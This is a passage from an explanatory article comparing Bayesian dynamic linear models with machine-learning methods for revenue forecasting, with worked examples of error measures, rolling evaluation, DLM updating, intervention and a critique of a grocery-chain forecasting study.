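# Machine Learning and Bayesian Dynamic Models for Revenue Forecasting

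## What revenue forecasting asks of a model

Revenue forecasting means estimating how much money an organisation will take in over a future period. Companies use the estimates to set budgets, prices and stock levels, and governments use them to decide how much they can spend. At one large American grocery chain, for example, managers want to know every week how much revenue each of 100 product categories will bring in at each of 9 groups of stores 12 weeks later, to help them decide on prices and promotions. *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue* (Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the models that a team from Duke University and the data-analytics company 84.51° built for this job.

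Revenue forecasters can choose between two families of methods. General learning algorithms, such as random forests, support vector machines and deep learning, use past examples to fit a flexible rule that predicts revenue from predictors such as price, promotion and season. Bayesian dynamic models estimate quantities such as the current level of sales and the current effect of a promotion, allow those quantities to change over time, and update the estimates by Bayes' rule whenever a new revenue figure comes in.

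### Horizon, history and predictors

A company forecasting its next quarter has much less data than the grocer. Gajewar and Bansal (2017), in *Revenue Forecasting for Enterprise Products*, forecast Microsoft's enterprise revenue by region, one to four quarters ahead. Their training data covered fiscal years 2009 to 2014, or 24 quarterly totals per region. A finance ministry forecasting tax receipts may face a harder task still, with a few decades of annual totals for each tax, a horizon of a year or more, and a legislature that can change the rate partway through.

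The forecasting problem changes with the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast extends. Next week's revenue usually resembles this week's, so a one-week forecast can rely on the latest figure. Many weeks ahead, that figure helps less, and the forecast depends mostly on trend and season. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) argue in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that the useful inputs and the best methods can both differ between short and long horizons. The grocery team saw some of this when one extension of their model lowered the error for 62% of the category and store-group pairs at one week ahead, but for 45% at twelve weeks.

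A short history is less of a problem when there are many related series. The grocer has only 104 weeks of data for each pair, but its 900 pairs give 93,600 weekly figures, and a model can estimate a small store group's response to a discount partly from what happened in the larger ones. Pooling helps less with holidays, because two years contain only two Christmases however many categories there are, and Yanchenko and colleagues judged that too few to estimate holiday effects directly. *Curriculum Learning in Deep Neural Networks for Financial Forecasting* (2019) reports that Microsoft's finance division chose its method by the length of the record. It used a simple rule of thumb for products with fewer than 6 quarters of revenue, and sorted the rest into groups with 6 to 13, 14 to 19, and more than 20 quarters.

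Predictors differ in whether the forecaster knows their future values. The grocery chain fixes its discounts several weeks ahead, so a forecaster can use the planned share of items on a temporary price cut, on the front page of the leaflet or on special display as known inputs. The price customers end up paying depends on which discounts individual shoppers receive, so the grocery team had to forecast that price before using it to forecast revenue. Gajewar and Bansal had the same problem with GDP and share prices. Investors forecasting a listed company often have a better predictor in guidance, the management's public statement of what it expects. *CAME* (Wu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) includes guidance in a next-quarter task covering 336 company-quarters at 12 large technology and platform firms.

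### Revenue and units sold

Revenue is price multiplied by units sold, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a shop sells 1,000 jars at 5 dollars and then 1,200 jars at 4 dollars, units rise by 20% and revenue falls by 4%. The difference matters because much of the evidence on retail forecasting concerns units. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) lists what contestants had to forecast in several contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The table compares four of the retail contests with the grocery and Microsoft tasks.

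| Task | Quantity | Series | History | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery chain, 2021 | Weekly revenue by category and store group | 900 | 104 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Microsoft, 2017 | Quarterly revenue by region | Undisclosed | 24 quarters | 1–4 quarters |
| Walmart, 2014 | Weekly dollar sales by department | 3,331 | 143 weeks | 1–39 weeks |
| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily dollar sales by store | 1,115 | 942 days | 1–48 days |
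| Corporación Favorita, 2018 | Daily units by product and store | about 210,000 | 1,684 days | 1–16 days |
| M5, 2020 | Daily units by product and store | 30,490 | 1,941 days | 1–28 days |

M5, which used Walmart data, is the best known of these. Its organisers weighted each series by its dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data, so errors on high-revenue products counted for more (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Entrants still forecast units, however, and forecasting revenue also requires a price forecast, which is easy where the retailer sets prices in advance and harder where discounts vary by customer. Single products in single stores also sell nothing on many days, while a whole category's weekly revenue rarely drops to zero, so a method that handles zeros well has an advantage in M5 that it would not have at the grocery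 chain.

### Scoring a single number

A point forecast is a single estimate of future revenue. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible value, so a manager can see, for example, a 5% chance that revenue will fall below $80,000. Forecasters evaluate the two with different measures.

For point forecasts, write $y_t$ for actual revenue in period $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast and $n$ for the number of periods forecast. Suppose revenue over three weeks was 100, 200 and 50 thousand dollars, against forecasts of 110, 180 and 60. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages the size of the misses as shares of actual revenue:

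$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat y_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Example: the misses are 10%, 10% and 20%, so MAPE is 13.3%.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) stays in dollars, and the squaring makes large misses weigh more:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

Example: the square root of (100 + 400 + 100) / 3 is 14.1 thousand dollars.

MAPE is popular in business because it is easy to understand and allows comparison between large and small categories. But it is undefined when actual revenue is zero, and it is lopsided, because a forecast of zero can never score worse than 100% while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a MAPE of 1% means little by itself, because the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value, might do as well on a very steady series.

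Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaled errors as a remedy. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average miss by the average change from one period to the next over the $T$ periods of training data, which is the error the naive forecast would have made there:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{s=2}^{T}|y_s-y_{s-1}|}$$

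Example: if past revenue moved by 20 thousand dollars in an average week, MASE is 13.3 / 20, or 0.67.

A MASE below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than the naive forecast's average one-step error. Forecasting 12 weeks ahead is harder than forecasting one step ahead, so a MASE above 1 at that horizon need not mean the model is bad. M5 used the squared version, which divides the mean squared error by the mean squared one-step change and takes the square root. Makridakis and colleagues chose squares because of the days with zero sales. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which is zero for a product that sells on fewer than half of all days, so an absolute measure would have rewarded forecasts of no sales.

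The best number to report therefore depends on the error measure, even when the forecaster's beliefs about the future are the same. In a very skewed case, next week's revenue might be equally likely to be 50, 100 or 200 thousand dollars. Forecasting the mean, about 117, gives the lowest expected squared error, while the median, 100, gives the lowest expected absolute error and 50 gives the lowest expected percentage error. The grocery team published forecasts tuned to MAPE in this way, so using MAPE to compare them with forecasts from an algorithm that minimised squared error would favour the team's forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that train only their own method on the measure used for ranking, though they also cite evidence that in large samples the mismatch has little effect on the results.

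### Scoring a distribution

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's stated intervals. With lower and upper limits $l_t$ and $u_t$, and an indicator $\mathbf{1}$ that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,l_t \le y_t \le u_t\,\right]$$

Example: if 43 of 52 weekly outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals, coverage is 83%, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

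Coverage alone is easy to game, since an absurdly wide interval contains everything. Quantile loss takes account of width as well. A quantile forecast $q$ at level $\alpha$ is the value that revenue should stay below with probability $\alpha$. The definition in *Quantile Loss (Quantile Score)*, a guide for users of the Python library scores, amounts to:

$$L_\alpha(q,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

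If a model forecasts a 0.9 quantile of 120, the quantile loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for an outcome of 130 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 for an outcome of 110.

A lower loss is better, and because the penalties are uneven, reporting the true 0.9 quantile minimizes the expected loss at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error. Averaging the loss over several levels scores most of the forecast distribution. *The M5 uncertainty competition* describes a second M5 contest that required forecasts of nine quantiles of each sales series, from 0.005 to 0.995.

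### Testing in the order of time

All these measures need forecasts of periods the model has not seen. The simplest approach is to hold back the last stretch of data and forecast it once. But Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or sudden shift in that stretch can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

Rolling evaluation repeats the test from successive dates, using only the data available at each date. The grocery team chose their model settings on the first year of data, then moved through the second year a week at a time, forecasting the next 12 weeks at each step. A short history allows few such tests. Gajewar and Bansal tested on fiscal year 2015, which gave them four forecasts at one quarter ahead but only one at four quarters ahead, their longest horizon.

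The tester also has to decide how often to refit the model as the date moves forward. A Bayesian dynamic model revises its estimates at every step. Hewamalage and colleagues note that learning algorithms are more commonly given the new figures as inputs and retrained only occasionally. A comparison that never retrains the algorithm will make it look less adaptable than it could be.

Shuffling weekly revenue records before splitting them into training and test data, as is standard elsewhere in machine learning, can make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Weeks 49 and 51 may land in the training data and week 50 in the test data. If revenue climbs by 10,000 dollars a week, the average of the two neighbours gives week 50 exactly. A forecast 12 weeks past the last observation has no later week to average with, and revenue by then is 120,000 dollars higher. *Time-Aware Validation of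 Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect on readings taken once a second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Under random splits, training and test scores stayed close for all six models. When the test set was the final 20% of the record, the two scores diverged sharply for the tree-based models. The gap may well be smaller for revenue, because readings a second apart resemble each other far more than weekly revenue figures do.

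Shuffling is sometimes acceptable. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports no difference between shuffled and time-ordered tests on foreign-exchange data, and finds shuffling adequate for typical datasets without a time structure. Hewamalage and colleagues also accept it for some short series, provided that the model uses only a fixed number of past values, its errors show no pattern, and the series' statistical behaviour does not change. Revenue with a trend fails the last condition unless the analyst first removes the trend, for instance by forecasting changes instead of levels. Rolling evaluation has limits too, because no test on past data can detect an abrupt market change after the last test date.

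Future information can also leak into training when the data are kept in date order. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that cutting a series into overlapping input windows before splitting it can leave later values in the training data. Rescaling a series by its overall average has a similar effect. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that using a predictor that was unavailable on the decision date confuses a model's skill with its access to information. Analysts can avoid this by rebuilding the data as they stood that day, before later revisions, which matters for any tax forecast that uses GDP. Wu and colleagues apply this rule to company revenue by using only documents and figures released by the forecast date.

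Pretrained forecasters, which are large neural networks trained on many unrelated series, raise a further problem because their training data may include the test series. The survey describes an audit in which one type of detector for this overlap proved unreliable, since a series can have a low error just because it is smooth. According to the survey, testing on data from after the network's training cutoff is a stronger safeguard.

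### The view from 2021

In the introduction to their grocery paper, Yanchenko and colleagues set out how they saw the two families in December 2021. Learning algorithms, they wrote, can improve accuracy, "especially in short-term forecasting and when time-variation is very limited", but are "challenging to interpret and typically neither probabilistic nor dynamic". Those two sentences contain four claims:

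1. On accuracy, learning algorithms can win, mainly at short horizons and where little changes.
2. On change over time, they typically have no mechanism for letting the relationship between predictors and revenue drift.
3. On interpretation, it is hard to see why they produce a given forecast.
4. On probability, they typically produce a single number and no distribution.

The team said Bayesian dynamic models had good accuracy in retail and called them "substantially preferable" for interpretation, probabilistic forecasts and intervention. In an intervention, a forecaster who knows something the data do not yet show deliberately changes the model's current beliefs.

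The paper supports this view with citations rather than a direct comparison. Its experiments compare only versions of a Bayesian dynamic model, and they don't test a random forest or neural network on the grocery data. Mike West, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote all three works it cites for the success of Bayesian models in retail. This doesn't make the view wrong, but it is the view of specialists in one of the two families of models.

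One claim can also be true of a method while another is false. A neural network that minimises quantile loss produces probabilities without becoming any easier to interpret, and an algorithm retrained every week can follow a changing market without being dynamic in the Bayesian sense. Each claim is therefore tested separately below, along with whether the word "typically" is still accurate after five years of newer methods.

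## The case for Bayesian dynamic models

The statisticians who make this case developed their methods on commercial forecasting problems. Jeff Harrison, who formulated dynamic linear models with Colin Stevens and others, left industry in 1972 to found the statistics department at the University of Warwick. Mike West joined him there in 1981. In Lopes and Ascolani's *A Conversation with Mike West* (2025), West recalls working with the chemicals company ICI on demand forecasts and with IBM on regional revenue forecasts. West and Harrison published their textbook, *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*, in 1989. By then West had moved to Duke, where his group's recent retail work uses data from 84.51°, which also partly funded it.

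In *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021) list what a retailer needs from a forecasting model. It should use prices and promotions, adapt when customers change, make sense to its users and let them override it, give probabilities, fit a business with many levels, and run automatically on a very large number of series. The case for dynamic models is that one framework does all of this. Yanchenko and colleagues are fairly generous to deep learning, whose methods "are sequential and can be probabilistic". But they object that these methods make it hard to see how a discount changes what a household buys, and so which households should get a coupon. The group was more critical of learning algorithms in the grocery paper eleven months later.

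### The two equations

A dynamic linear model (DLM) consists of two equations. The observation equation links revenue in week $t$ to the state vector, and the state equation describes how the state vector moves from one week to the next:

$$y_t = F_t'\theta_t + \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim N(0, v_t)$$

$$\theta_t = G_t\theta_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad \omega_t \sim N(0, W_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the state vector, $F_t$ is a list of known weights and predictor values, and $G_t$ is a known matrix that carries last week's state forward. The noise terms $\nu_t$ and $\omega_t$ are normally distributed with mean zero and variances $v_t$ and $W_t$. A storm that keeps shoppers at home one Saturday belongs in $\nu_t$ because revenue recovers the next week, whereas a rival shop opening across the street belongs in $\omega_t$ because it changes the level of revenue from then on.

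Suppose the state vector for one product category has three elements: a level of 100 thousand dollars, growth of 0.5 thousand a week, and a discount effect of 0.3 thousand for each percentage point of items on a temporary price cut. With $x_t$ as the percentage of items on discount, the model is:

$$F_t = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\x_t\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

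The first row of $G$ adds the growth to the level, so next week's level is 100.5. If the chain plans to discount 20% of the items next week, the forecast is 100.5 + 0.3 × 20 = 106.5. The forecast for 12 weeks ahead, with no discounts planned, is 100 + 12 × 0.5 = 106.

Seasonal terms come in pairs. One term gives the current height of a wave, and the other fixes its position in the cycle. In the grocery study, Yanchenko and colleagues used a single smooth wave that repeats every 52 weeks, so $G$ turns the pair through 1/52 of a circle each week. If the wave is at zero and rising, it peaks 13 weeks later. A single slow wave can describe soup that sells better in winter, but it cannot produce a spike at Christmas. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (Berry and West, 2018) combines a complete seven-day cycle with two yearly waves to model one store's total daily sales of spaghetti.

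The grocery team fitted the equations to the logarithm of revenue, so effects that add in the equations multiply revenue. A discount term that adds 0.08 to log revenue raises revenue by about 8% in both large and small store groups.

If $W_t$ is zero, the coefficients never change and the DLM is an ordinary regression. A forecaster who doubts that the coefficients change can fit one version with fixed coefficients and one with changing coefficients to the same data, then compare them.

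### One update in full

The simplest DLM has a single state, the level, which each week equals last week's level plus a random step. The lecture notes *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models*, which follow West and Harrison's book, derive its update rules. Suppose the latest estimate of the level is $m = 100$ thousand dollars with variance $C = 4$, the noise variance is $v = 16$, and the discount factor is $\delta = 0.8$. The first three rows of the table are computed before the week's revenue is known, and the rest after it comes in at 110 thousand dollars.

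| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance of this week's level | $R = C/\delta$ | 4 / 0.8 = 5 |
| Variance of the revenue forecast | $Q = R + v$ | 5 + 16 = 21 |
| 90% interval for revenue | $m \pm 1.645\sqrt{Q}$ | 92.5 to 107.5 |
| Forecast error | $e = y - m$ | 110 − 100 = 10 |
| Share of the error that moves the level | $A = R/Q$ | 5 / 21 = 0.238 |
| New level | $m + Ae$ | 102.4 |
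| New variance of the level | $Av$ | 3.81 |

Revenue was above the forecast interval, but the level rose by only 2.4. Of the forecast variance of 21, 16 came from one-week noise and 5 from uncertainty about the level, so Bayes' rule attributes 5/21 of the error to the level and the rest to noise. If $v$ had been 1 instead of 16, the same observation would have raised the level to 108.3.

Forecasts further ahead start from the new estimate. This model has no growth term, so the forecast is 102.4 for every future week, but the uncertainty grows because the level takes another random step each week. With a step variance of $W$, the variance of the forecast $k$ weeks ahead is:

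$$Q(k) = C + kW + v$$

The discount factor implies that the next step has variance 3.81 × 0.25, or about 0.95. If the variance stays the same every week, the forecast standard deviation is 4.6 one week ahead and 5.6 twelve weeks ahead, so the 90% interval widens from about 95–110 to about 93–112.

### What the discount factor does

$W_t$ is the hardest part of a DLM to specify by hand. A state vector with a level, one seasonal wave and three discount effects has six elements, so $W_t$ has 21 separate entries, and few managers could say how much the effect of a leaflet tends to drift when the seasonal wave does. There is a mathematical difficulty as well. As the lecture notes *Discounting* show, whenever the state vector has more than one element, infinitely many choices of $W_t$ represent the same series equally well. A discount factor replaces all those entries with one number:

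$$W_t = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,G_t C_{t-1} G_t'$$

In this formula, $C_{t-1}$ is the variance matrix of last week's state estimate. This variance grows by 25% between one observation and the next at $\delta = 0.8$, and by about 1% at $\delta = 0.99$.

The discount factor also determines how much past revenue affects the level. After many weeks, the level in the simple model becomes a weighted average of past revenue in which each week counts $\delta$ times as much as the week after it. The latest three weeks carry about half the weight at 0.8, while at 0.99 it takes the latest 69 weeks to reach half. A lower value makes the level adjust sooner to a real change but also react more to noise. The later section on changing revenue patterns covers how well this trade-off works in practice. Berry and West put typical values between 0.97 and 0.99 and find that forecasts differ little within that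 range. The value of 0.8 used here is much lower, to make the arithmetic easier to see.

Different parts of a model can have different discount factors. In the spaghetti model, Berry and West used 0.995 for the trend and price terms and 0.999 for the seasonal terms, values they chose from earlier analyses of total sales. The R package *exdqlm* (2026) applies this formula and also accepts a separate factor for each block of the state vector.

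Forecasters usually choose the factor by trying several on past data. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* compares four on the monthly exchange rate between the dollar and the pound from 1975 to 1984. The average absolute error was almost the same for all four: 0.019 with a factor of 1, which gives old and new data equal weight, and 0.018 with 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7. The predictive density, which measures how probable each model made the figures that then arrived, differed much more. Compared with its value at 1, it was about 37 times as high at 0.9, 18 times as high at 0.8 and under 3 times as high at 0.7, so the data favoured giving older figures less weight, but not too much less.

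That score uses only one-step-ahead forecasts, which is a drawback for a grocer who plans 12 weeks ahead. West (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Multivariate Time Series*, warns that a model with a high one-step score may forecast poorly at longer horizons. He cites studies in which models rebuilt for each horizon beat a single model used for all horizons.

Long horizons cause a second problem, because applying the discount again for each week ahead compounds the uncertainty. In the worked example, the variance of the level would reach 3.81 / 0.8¹², or 55, after 12 weeks, and the standard deviation of the forecast would be 8.5 instead of 5.6. *Discounting* recommends fixing $W$ at its next-week value for all future weeks, as the example did.

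### Intervention

In the worked example, the variance of the level falls to 3.81 whatever revenue turns out to be. If the week's revenue had been 160 instead of 110, the level would have moved to 114.3, but 23% of the following week's forecast error would still have gone into the level. Estimating the noise variance from the data, as most applications do, only partly solves this. If the estimate of 16 rests on 19 earlier weeks, a forecast error of 10 raises it to 19 and so widens later intervals, but the share of each error that moves the level follows the same fixed schedule. With a constant discount factor, the model therefore adapts no faster after a shock than before it unless a person or a separate monitoring rule intervenes.

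In *Subjective intervention in formal models* (1989), West and Harrison treat the model as one component of a forecasting system that also includes its users, and derive ways to add a user's knowledge to the model before the data arrive. They illustrate how intervention works with two time series, which are too few to show how often a manager's judgement improves a forecast.

Suppose the forecaster in the worked example learns that a competing shop has just closed, but doesn't know how much of its trade she will gain. She can leave the forecast at 100 and raise the prior variance of the level from 5 to 50. The variance of the revenue forecast becomes 66, the 90% interval widens to 87–113, and the level estimate now moves by 50/66 of any forecast error. The same revenue of 110 moves the level to 107.6 instead of 102.4. If the extra trade is real, the estimate has moved most of the way to 110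 in a week. If revenue drops back to 100 the week after, the level estimate is 103.9, compared with 101.8 without the intervention.

A forecaster who also knows the direction of the change can adjust the mean. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* reproduces a textbook example from West and Harrison about Kurit, a drug with monthly sales of about 143 units. When a competing drug, Burnit, leaves the market, the company expects demand for Kurit to double but is far from sure. The forecaster raises the expected level to 286 and its variance from 25 to 920. If sales are then 326, the estimated level rises to 322. Without the intervention, it would have risen only to about 180, and with sales steady at 326 the model would have needed 11 months to close nine-tenths of the gap.

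Nobody can watch hundreds of series this closely, so Berry and West want models that run unattended and flag exceptions. A simple rule would raise an alarm whenever an error is large compared with the standard deviation of the forecast. The error of 10 in the worked example is 2.2 standard deviations, and an error at least that large happens by chance in about 3% of weeks. With that threshold, a chain with 900 series would get about 26 false alarms a week. The rule therefore has to be stricter, which makes it miss smaller changes.

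Holidays call for a different kind of intervention, because their dates are known in advance and their effects soon pass. The forecaster can treat the week's revenue as missing, so that a Christmas spike doesn't raise the estimated level in January. When Yanchenko and colleagues did this in the grocery data for the weeks of Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, average MAPE fell by about 7–8%. That drop reflects how much those weeks had added to the average error, and doesn't mean that the model had learned to forecast Christmas.

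### Linking many series

A retailer could fit a separate DLM to each of its 900 series with the formulas above, but the forecasts for a small store group would then use no data from the larger ones. A single model of all 900 series could use data from every series to forecast the others. With six state elements per series, that model would have 5,400 state elements and a variance matrix with 14.6 million distinct entries, compared with a total of 18,900 entries for the separate models.

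Statisticians can shrink the joint model by assuming that a few common factors drive all the series, but they then usually lose the simple formulas. When both a factor and each series' response to it are unknown, the model multiplies two unknown quantities and the exact update no longer applies. The standard substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the answer with a long run of random draws and normally has to start again when new data arrive. MCMC can become impractical with fairly few series. West puts the limit at around 20 for the problem of finding which series depend directly on which others.

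West's group avoids this with a strategy it calls "decouple/recouple": keep a separate model for each series, and link the models by passing information between them. Multi-scale modelling is the version that suits retail, where totals are easier to read than their parts. The grocery team applied it to each category in three steps:

1. Fit a DLM to the category's total revenue across all 9 store groups, with average discounts as predictors.
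2. Take that model's current estimates of the discount effects.
3. Fit a DLM to the category's revenue in each store group, with the store group's own discounts multiplied by those estimates as predictors.

Suppose the model of the chain's totals finds that each percentage point of items on a price cut adds 0.004 to log revenue. A small store group with 20% of its items on a price cut then gets a predictor value of 20 × 0.004 = 0.08. The coefficient on this predictor is 1 if the group's customers respond as the chain's customers do on average, and 0.5 if they respond half as strongly. Only this coefficient has to be estimated from the store group's data, and it can drift over time like any other state element.

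By the third step each chain-wide estimate is a single number, so every store-group model keeps its exact update and needs no MCMC. The models can run in parallel, and computing time grows in proportion to the number of series. Using single numbers ignores the uncertainty in the estimates, which makes the revenue intervals slightly too narrow. Berry and West's original version keeps that uncertainty. It draws many possible values of the shared factor from the model of the totals, runs an approximate update in each product's model for every draw, and gives more weight to the draws that predicted the product's sales better. This is still simulation, but it takes little computing because the draws are independent and each update is fast.

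Berry and West tried the method on 17 spaghetti products in one store. Sales of a single product are too erratic to show a clear weekly pattern, so the authors estimated the day-of-week effect from the store's total spaghetti sales. For the four products they report in detail, sharing this effect lowered the average squared error by 3% to 6% over horizons of 1 to 14 days. For both the shared and the separate models, they show only the best of four settings for each product, error measure and horizon, chosen after seeing the test results. This overstates the accuracy of both models and makes differences of a few per cent hard to trust.

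Models can also share information other than seasonal patterns. *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models* (2020) describes models of soda sales that take day-of-week effects, holiday effects and a forecast of total soda sales from a single DLM. The household study by Yanchenko and colleagues applies this approach to individual shoppers, who don't buy any given product in most weeks. One model forecasts whether the household will visit the store, and later ones forecast its total spending, its spending in the category and sub-category, and then the number of items it buys. Each forecast feeds the next, so the model for a particular soda can use the household's steadier pattern of spending on soda in general.

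### The grocery study

The grocery team tested these ideas on revenue for all 900 pairs of category and store group, choosing discount factors on the first of the two years and forecasting the second. Their baseline was a separate DLM for each pair, with a trend, a yearly wave and the pair's own discounts. They dropped discount predictors from categories that the chain rarely discounts, including several kinds of alcohol. Where a predictor stayed constant for many weeks, they added a little random noise to it, a technique they credit to machine learning, because the effect of a discount that never varies cannot be separated from the level of sales.

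They then compared the baseline with three extensions. One added a forecast of the net price, which is the average price customers pay after discounts. Another added the shared discount information from the multi-scale steps, and the third added both.

| Added to the baseline | Pairs with lower MAPE, 1 week ahead | Pairs with lower MAPE, 12 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Net price forecast | 31% | 28% |
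| Shared discount information | 62% | 45% |
| Both | 52% | 37% |

Shared discount information did best at both horizons, but at 12 weeks, the horizon the chain cares about, it did not improve the forecasts for 55% of the pairs. Net price improved the forecasts for fewer than a third, and adding it to the shared information reduced the number of pairs that improved. One likely reason is that errors in the price forecast carried over into the revenue forecast.

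The team's answer is to use the extension only for the pairs that benefit. That works if the same pairs keep benefiting, which one test year cannot establish. If an extension made no real difference, about half the pairs would still show a lower MAPE by chance, so 45% on its own isn't evidence of a gain. The percentages also don't measure how much each pair gained or lost.

The detailed results are better evidence that some of the gains are real. Sharing information improved forecasts of broth and dry soup in a small store group but did little in the larger ones, as theory predicts, since a small group has the least information of its own. Forecasts of sugar and sweeteners improved in large and small groups alike. For baked sweet goods, however, shared information made the forecasts too high from about week 35 to week 50. The team also found that pairs with better 12-week forecasts had better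 1-week forecasts, although both results come from the same year of data.

The study shows that a retailer can run linked dynamic models on 900 revenue series at a 12-week horizon, and that linking them helps in some categories and hurts in others. It cannot show that dynamic models are more accurate than any other method, because it compared them only with one another, without even a naive forecast that repeats last year's revenue for the same week.

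Two of the six authors worked at 84.51°, and one of them, Andrew Cron, also co-wrote PyBats, the open-source software that ran the models. The company's involvement gave the study real planning data and a realistic horizon. It also means that the people who built the method evaluated it, using revenue figures they published only after multiplying them by a random factor. The team was well placed to add a learning algorithm to the comparison.

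### The published discussion

*Applied Stochastic Models in Business and Industry*, which published the grocery paper, invited six commentaries and printed a reply. The sharpest exchange was about intervention. In *Discussion of "Multivariate dynamic modeling for Bayesian forecasting of business revenue"*, Korobilis and Montoya-Blandón (2023) praise the DLM as a framework but argue that in its standard form the forecaster chooses only the starting values, and the data alone then update the estimates. They recommend a more general form of discounting that combines last week's estimate with an expert's opinion every week, with an explicit weight on each.

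Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2023) reject this premise in *Reply to Discussions of Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting*. They write that Bayesian forecasters have always kept their models open to intervention, and that changing the discount factor over time has long been part of that. They are right about the field, as the 1989 paper and the Kurit example show. But the critics' description fits the grocery study. Apart from the exercise with holiday weeks, its forecasts came from models that updated on data and planned discounts, with no manager's judgement added. The study therefore tests how dynamic models perform without intervention, and offers no evidence on the benefits of intervention, which Yanchenko and colleagues value highly.

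Korobilis and Montoya-Blandón also conclude from the results that these sales are hard to forecast 12 weeks ahead. They point to exchange rates, oil prices and interest rates, where elaborate models often fail to beat a naive forecast, and suggest that a company in that position might forecast something easier, such as whether sales will rise or fall. A naive benchmark would have shown whether the same is true of grocery revenue. They also suggest letting the model pick different predictors each week, but the team prefers to keep a model's predictors until its forecasts get worse or a switch looks likely to help.

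Several commentators asked whether all nine store groups should share information. Bernaciak, Griffin and Manolopoulou (2023) noted that the benefit depends on how alike the groups are, and Mike So and Cathy Chen proposed sharing only within blocks of similar groups or categories. In its reply, the team accepted both points and added that a retailer could often form the blocks from what it already knows about geography and product types. Sharing within blocks might help with the 55% of pairs that the extension failed to improve, but the team did not test it. Bernaciak and colleagues also pointed out that sharing allows forecasts for a new product with no sales history, which a separate model for each series cannot produce.

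Phillip Yelland, who has led forecasting work at several large companies, wrote about practical problems such as unreliable records of promotions and users who alter forecasts after the model has produced them. If a manager adds 10% to a published forecast, the state vector does not change, and next week's forecast starts from the same level as before. If she instead intervenes by changing the level inside the model, the new belief carries forward, and the model corrects it as later revenue comes in. West and Harrison's approach lets her intervene this way, provided she can express what she knows as a shift in a level or an effect and say how sure she is.

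So and Chen also asked how the models would cope with a rare event such as the COVID-19 pandemic. In their reply, Yanchenko and colleagues pointed to monitoring and intervention in general terms, but admitted that it is hard to predict how such an event would affect different categories and store groups, and that the structure for sharing information might have to change. Raising the prior variance of all 900 levels at once would at least let the models adapt quickly, without anyone having to predict which categories will gain or lose. However, forecast intervals would then be very wide in the weeks when managers most need guidance. Because the models share estimates, a misjudged change to a category's total would also reach all nine of its store groups. Yanchenko and colleagues conclude that more research is needed on how best to intervene in a large, interdependent system.

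## The case for random forests, support vector machines and deep learning

A forecaster who builds a dynamic model decides in advance what revenue depends on. Forecasters who use learning algorithms use the data to decide more of this. They arrange past weeks in a table, with revenue in one column and possible predictors in the others, and an algorithm searches for a rule that links them. In *Analytics of Business Time Series Using Machine Learning and Bayesian Inference*, Pavlyshenko (2022) calls sales prediction "rather a regression problem than a time series problem". He was on the team that won a Kaggle contest on demand for Grupo Bimbo's bakery products.

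Practitioners claim several advantages for these methods. The forecaster does not have to specify the shape of a relationship beforehand. The algorithm finds interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another, and can handle hundreds of predictors. A single model can also learn from thousands of series at once, which often matters more than the choice of algorithm when each series is short.

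### Promotions in holiday weeks

Suppose a category earns 100 thousand dollars in an ordinary week, 106 with a promotion, 110 in a holiday week and 124 in a holiday week with a promotion. The promotion adds 6 in an ordinary week and 14 in a holiday week, so a regression with one promotion effect and one holiday effect can't fit all four figures. If the data contain equally many weeks of each kind, its best fit is a base of 98, plus 10 for a promotion and 14 for a holiday.

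| Week | Actual revenue | Additive regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Promotion only | 106 | 108 | 106 |
| Holiday only | 110 | 112 | 110 |
| Both | 124 | 122 | 124 |

Real data contain few holidays, which makes the regression worse in the weeks that matter most. With 70 ordinary weeks, 28 with only a promotion, 4 with only a holiday and 2 with both, it is off by 0.1 in ordinary weeks and by 5 in promoted holiday weeks. Taking logarithms, as the grocery team did, makes the effects multiply but helps only a little. With equal numbers of each kind of week, the regression is still off by about 1.5% in every kind.

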